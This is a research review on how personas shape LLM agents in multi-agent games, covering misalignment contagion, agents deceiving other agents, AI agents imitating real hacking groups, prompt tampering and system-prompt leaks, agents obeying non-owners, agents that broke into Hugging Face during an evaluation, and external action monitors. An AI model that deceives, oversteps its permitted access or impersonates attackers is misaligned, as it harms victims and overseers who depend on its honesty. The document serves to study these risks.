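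Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, looked for the start of this process in three-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken (which has the same structure as Snowdrift). In each of a game's five rounds, the players exchanged messages and then chose whether to cooperate, with payoffs calculated for each pair of players.

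All three personas described a competitive game player. The default persona added only that the player should read the instructions and follow the required format. The benevolent persona also valued honesty and the well-being of others, while the malicious one was to win by any means necessary and lie if that helped. In some games all three players had the default persona, and in others each player had a different one. The team ran more than 3,500 games with four models.

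To measure the spread, the researchers gave the default player questionnaires before and after the game, covering 12 traits with up to 1,000 yes-or-no questions each. A trait's score was the share of answers that matched it. Six traits were pro-social (such as agreeableness), four were antisocial (such as Machiavellianism), and two concerned attitudes to risk.

The table shows how the default player's Machiavellianism score changed, in percentage points. The last two columns come from games in which the researchers tried to prevent the change by adding text before every turn:

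| Model | All players default | One of each persona | System prompt repeated | System prompt and trait statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

A malicious player can't have caused the changes in games with only default players, so the difference between the first two columns measures contagion better than either column alone. That difference is 30 points for Llama and 11 for DeepSeek, but only 1 for the other two models. Qwen became less Machiavellian after playing. Contagion is therefore plausible for two of the four models. The comparison isn't exact, because the mixed games added a benevolent player along with the malicious one.

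Repeating the system prompt made matters worse. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model has traits its system prompt doesn't mention, such as a tendency to agree or cooperate. But the repeated prompt began by calling the agent a competitive game player, so each repetition may have encouraged it to compete. Repeating a benevolent player's prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

The team's remedy was to tell the model about its implicit traits. If a model agreed with at least 85 percent of the statements in a trait's questionnaire before the game, the researchers told it that it adhered to statements from that questionnaire. One statement was that it is important to treat other people with kindness and respect. The method does not require access to a model's weights or activations.

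Adding the trait statements worked well on the team's own measure. In mixed games, 12 of the 24 pro-social scores (six per model) fell significantly without intervention, 18 fell with the system prompt repeated, and only three fell with the trait statements added. The results for antisocial traits were also better, although Llama's agreement that the ends justify the means still rose by 20 points.

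However, the remedy and the measurement used the same questionnaires. Telling a model that it believes in kindness would probably make it more likely to agree with similar statements afterward, whether or not it would play differently. The method also preserves whichever of the 12 traits a model starts with, so it would reinforce a strong Machiavellian tendency too.

It is unclear whether the change would spread beyond the default player, because Chang and colleagues measured only that player. If each agent passed on half of its own change to the next, about 3 percent would remain after five steps. The scores also don't distinguish a lasting change from sensible caution toward a player who has just lied. Researchers could test this by moving the default player to a new game with cooperative partners and checking whether the change persists. Retaliation aimed only at the malicious player should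 stop there.

Removing malicious personas wouldn't remove all hostile conduct, because agents can deceive others without a persona that calls for it. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources under prompts that mentioned neither deception nor strategy. The agents deceived others in 28.65 percent of messages when their goals were aligned and in 21.65 percent when they competed. These figures don't show that shared goals make agents less honest, because the rate per message also depends on how many messages offer a chance to deceive.

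The change in Chang and colleagues' study came from the conversation, not from further training, so a practical safeguard is to limit what agents carry from one task to the next. A program could pass on the moves and agreed facts without the full messages. This would also discard useful warnings about a dishonest partner, so operators would need to record those separately. They should judge any remedy by its effect on the group. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues simulate uncooperative agents in a shared-resource task in *The Subtle Art of Defection* and measure how long the system survives, a measure that a model can't improve just by giving nicer answers.

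### Imitation and blame

Investigators often attribute a cyberattack by comparing the intruder's methods with those of known groups. If an agent can adopt a group's methods from a description, investigators may blame the wrong group.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the personas of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, based on public profiles. The agents attacked simulated networks defended by other AI agents. Regardless of persona, all ten experiments in a company network ended in compromise, while all ten in a military network ended in a successful defense or a stalemate.

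In the ten experiments that ended in compromise, 55 to 80 percent of the observed methods matched the assigned group's profile. The researchers conclude that victims could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, and that attribution based on methods is collapsing.

The match rates alone don't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose 14 of an agent's 20 methods appear in the profile of the group it imitates, a 70 percent match. If 13 of the 20 also appear in another group's profile, the result barely distinguishes the two groups. An agent without a persona might score almost as well if many groups use the same common methods. The experiments covered five groups, two networks and two defender models, which works out to one run per combination, so chance could also account for some of the range.

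The team measured the outcome of the attack, how closely it matched the profile and how well it avoided detection. They did not measure whom an investigator would judge responsible. Investigators can also use evidence other than the attacker's methods, such as intelligence reports, payment records and the choice of target. As in the earlier study of agents with equilibrium advice, most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software.

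Even imperfect imitation could weaken a case against a suspect. Suppose investigators initially put the chance that a certain group is responsible at 50 percent. The group's typical pattern of methods appears in 80 percent of its own attacks and 10 percent of attacks by others. Finding the pattern raises the probability of guilt to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 percent. If imitation becomes easy and the pattern appears in 40 percent of attacks by others, finding it raises the probability only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 67 percent. A victim who retaliates only when at least 75 percent sure would act in the first case but not in the second.

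Attackers who imitate another group can lead investigators to a particular innocent party. Imitation also helps guilty groups, because a group that did carry out an attack could claim that someone had copied it. Balassone and colleagues also describe how attackers who use the same AI agents may end up with similar methods even when nobody is trying to imitate anyone, which leaves investigators with too many suspects.

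Governments can respond by giving less weight to similarities in method and requiring independent evidence before they blame anyone. They could also test how often investigators are misled by giving them records of simulated attacks, some by agents with a group's persona and some by agents without one, and asking them to name the likely culprit without knowing which was which. The rate of false accusations would be more informative than how closely the attacks match a group's profile.

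### A small change to the prompt

An agent's prompt may tell it to maximize its score and also describe it as cautious. If someone changes "cautious" to "bold", a reviewer who checks only the goal will miss the change, even though it can greatly affect how the agent plays. In the AI development race, changing the risk persona moved one model from almost never choosing the unsafe option to almost always choosing it.

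*Structured but Fragile* (2026) compared language models' security decisions with game-theoretic solutions on attack graphs derived from real threats. The models often found strong strategies, but small changes in how the problem was represented or framed could change their choices significantly.

Changing one agent may also affect the outcome for everyone else. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Modulate LLM Risk Aversion in Multi-Agent Strategic Settings* used a seven-player version of the board game Diplomacy set in ancient China. In the control condition, the state of Yan won 7 of 11 games. When one agent received prompts each round based on the I Ching, a Chinese divination text, Yan and Chu dominated together. The study included only 41 games across four conditions, and 7 wins in 11 is compatible with a true win rate of about 35 to 85 percent, so the exact pattern of winners may not replicate.

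An operator who wants a more assertive negotiator could change the prompt, and so could an intruder. Outsiders may not need access to the stored prompt to influence the agent. In the staged attacks of *Agents of Chaos*, some agents followed requests from people who were not their owners, which led to unintended access. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) concludes that a determined adversary can steer a model away from the persona in its system prompt, and that operators shouldn't expect the prompt to stay private. An opponent who learns from a leaked prompt that a defender is "cautious" may be able to predict which server it will guard.

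In May 2025, xAI stated that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The case shows that unauthorized prompt changes are a real problem in deployed systems. But the change was an instruction, not a persona, and Grok wasn't playing against an opponent, so the case isn't evidence that a persona has changed a deployed agent's strategy.

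In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which shows that language-model agents can take real adversarial action. In its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, attributed the attack mainly to the agents' interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked, so the case is not evidence of a persona's influence.

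For an intruder who can edit a prompt, a persona's main advantage over a direct order is that it attracts less attention. A direct order would arguably be more reliable. An instruction to play safely made one model more aggressive in Ludo, and an intruder's persona could also have an unintended effect. Well-meant edits by operators may be the more common danger, because they require no intruder and nobody is looking for them.

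Operators can keep a record of every version of the full prompt and require a second person to approve changes. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* also recommends enforcing important limits outside the model, for example with fixed checks before consequential actions. Kekatos and colleagues built such a system for agents on simulated missions. Separate monitors check an agent's location, its earlier actions and the meaning of its next action, and the system combines their results into a decision that people can audit. In four out of five episodes where the system refused an action, the agent still reached a permitted outcome.

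Outside checks work only for conduct that a rule can forbid. A defender that guards the same server every day breaks no rule, but an attacker can exploit the habit. Finding that kind of change requires comparing how the agent plays before and after the edit.

### Testing what the persona does

The game with two servers from the discussion of cyber conflict is a convenient test because its equilibrium is easy to calculate. If server A is worth a and server B is worth b, the defender should guard A with probability a/(a + b), and the attacker should choose A with probability b/(a + b):

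| Value of A and B | Defender guards A | Attacker chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 and 3 | 25% | 75% |

Before interpreting an agent's choices as strategy, researchers should check that the program applies the rules correctly and that the agent can follow the game, as Pham and colleagues did. Researchers should also run the same prompt several times, because some variation is normal. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that models can change their decisions in a crisis simulation when the prompt is reworded or run again.

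The simplest way to test whether a persona drives strategy is to remove it and leave everything else in place, including any instruction to use the payoffs. If the agent guards A in 74 percent of games without a persona and 98 percent with a "cautious" one, the persona accounts for a 24-point rise. This comparison is more informative than the distance from 75 percent because many models randomize badly.

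The next step is to reword the persona. "Careful" and "prudent" should have roughly the same effect as "cautious". If they don't, the result depends on a particular word, and attributing it to caution in general is misleading.

Varying the payoffs shows whether the agent still responds to incentives. When A's value rises from 3 to 9, the agent without a persona might go from guarding A 74 percent of the time to 88 percent. If the agent with a persona stays at 98 percent, the test is ambiguous because that rate had little room to rise. Reversing the values so that B is worth three times as much as A resolves the ambiguity, because an agent that still guards A 98 percent of the time is ignoring the payoffs.

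A further test swaps the roles, so that the agent with the persona attacks. If servers A and B are worth 3 and 1, it should now choose A much less often than B. If it mostly chooses A in both roles, it may simply be drawn to the more valuable server. The equivalent test in a crisis simulation exchanges the leaders' profiles but keeps each state's weapons, territory and goals the same.

Finally, researchers can vary the opponent. Over repeated rounds, a defender should learn to guard B against a program that always attacks B, and A against one that always attacks A. If the agent adapts without the persona but not with it, the persona is making it exploitable. To check whether a hostile game affects how the agent treats later opponents, researchers can have it play a hostile opponent and then a cooperative one, once with the earlier messages in its prompt and once without them.

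About 100 games per condition give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 75 and 90 percent. Testing four versions of the prompt (one without a persona and three wordings of it) with two roles, two sets of payoffs and two opponents requires 32 conditions, or 3,200 games. That is practical for a game with a single move. For a long crisis simulation, researchers could begin by removing the persona and swapping the profiles, then test the other changes if either alters the result. They should also keep the model version fixed, since an update by the provider could change the agent's play as much as a new persona would.
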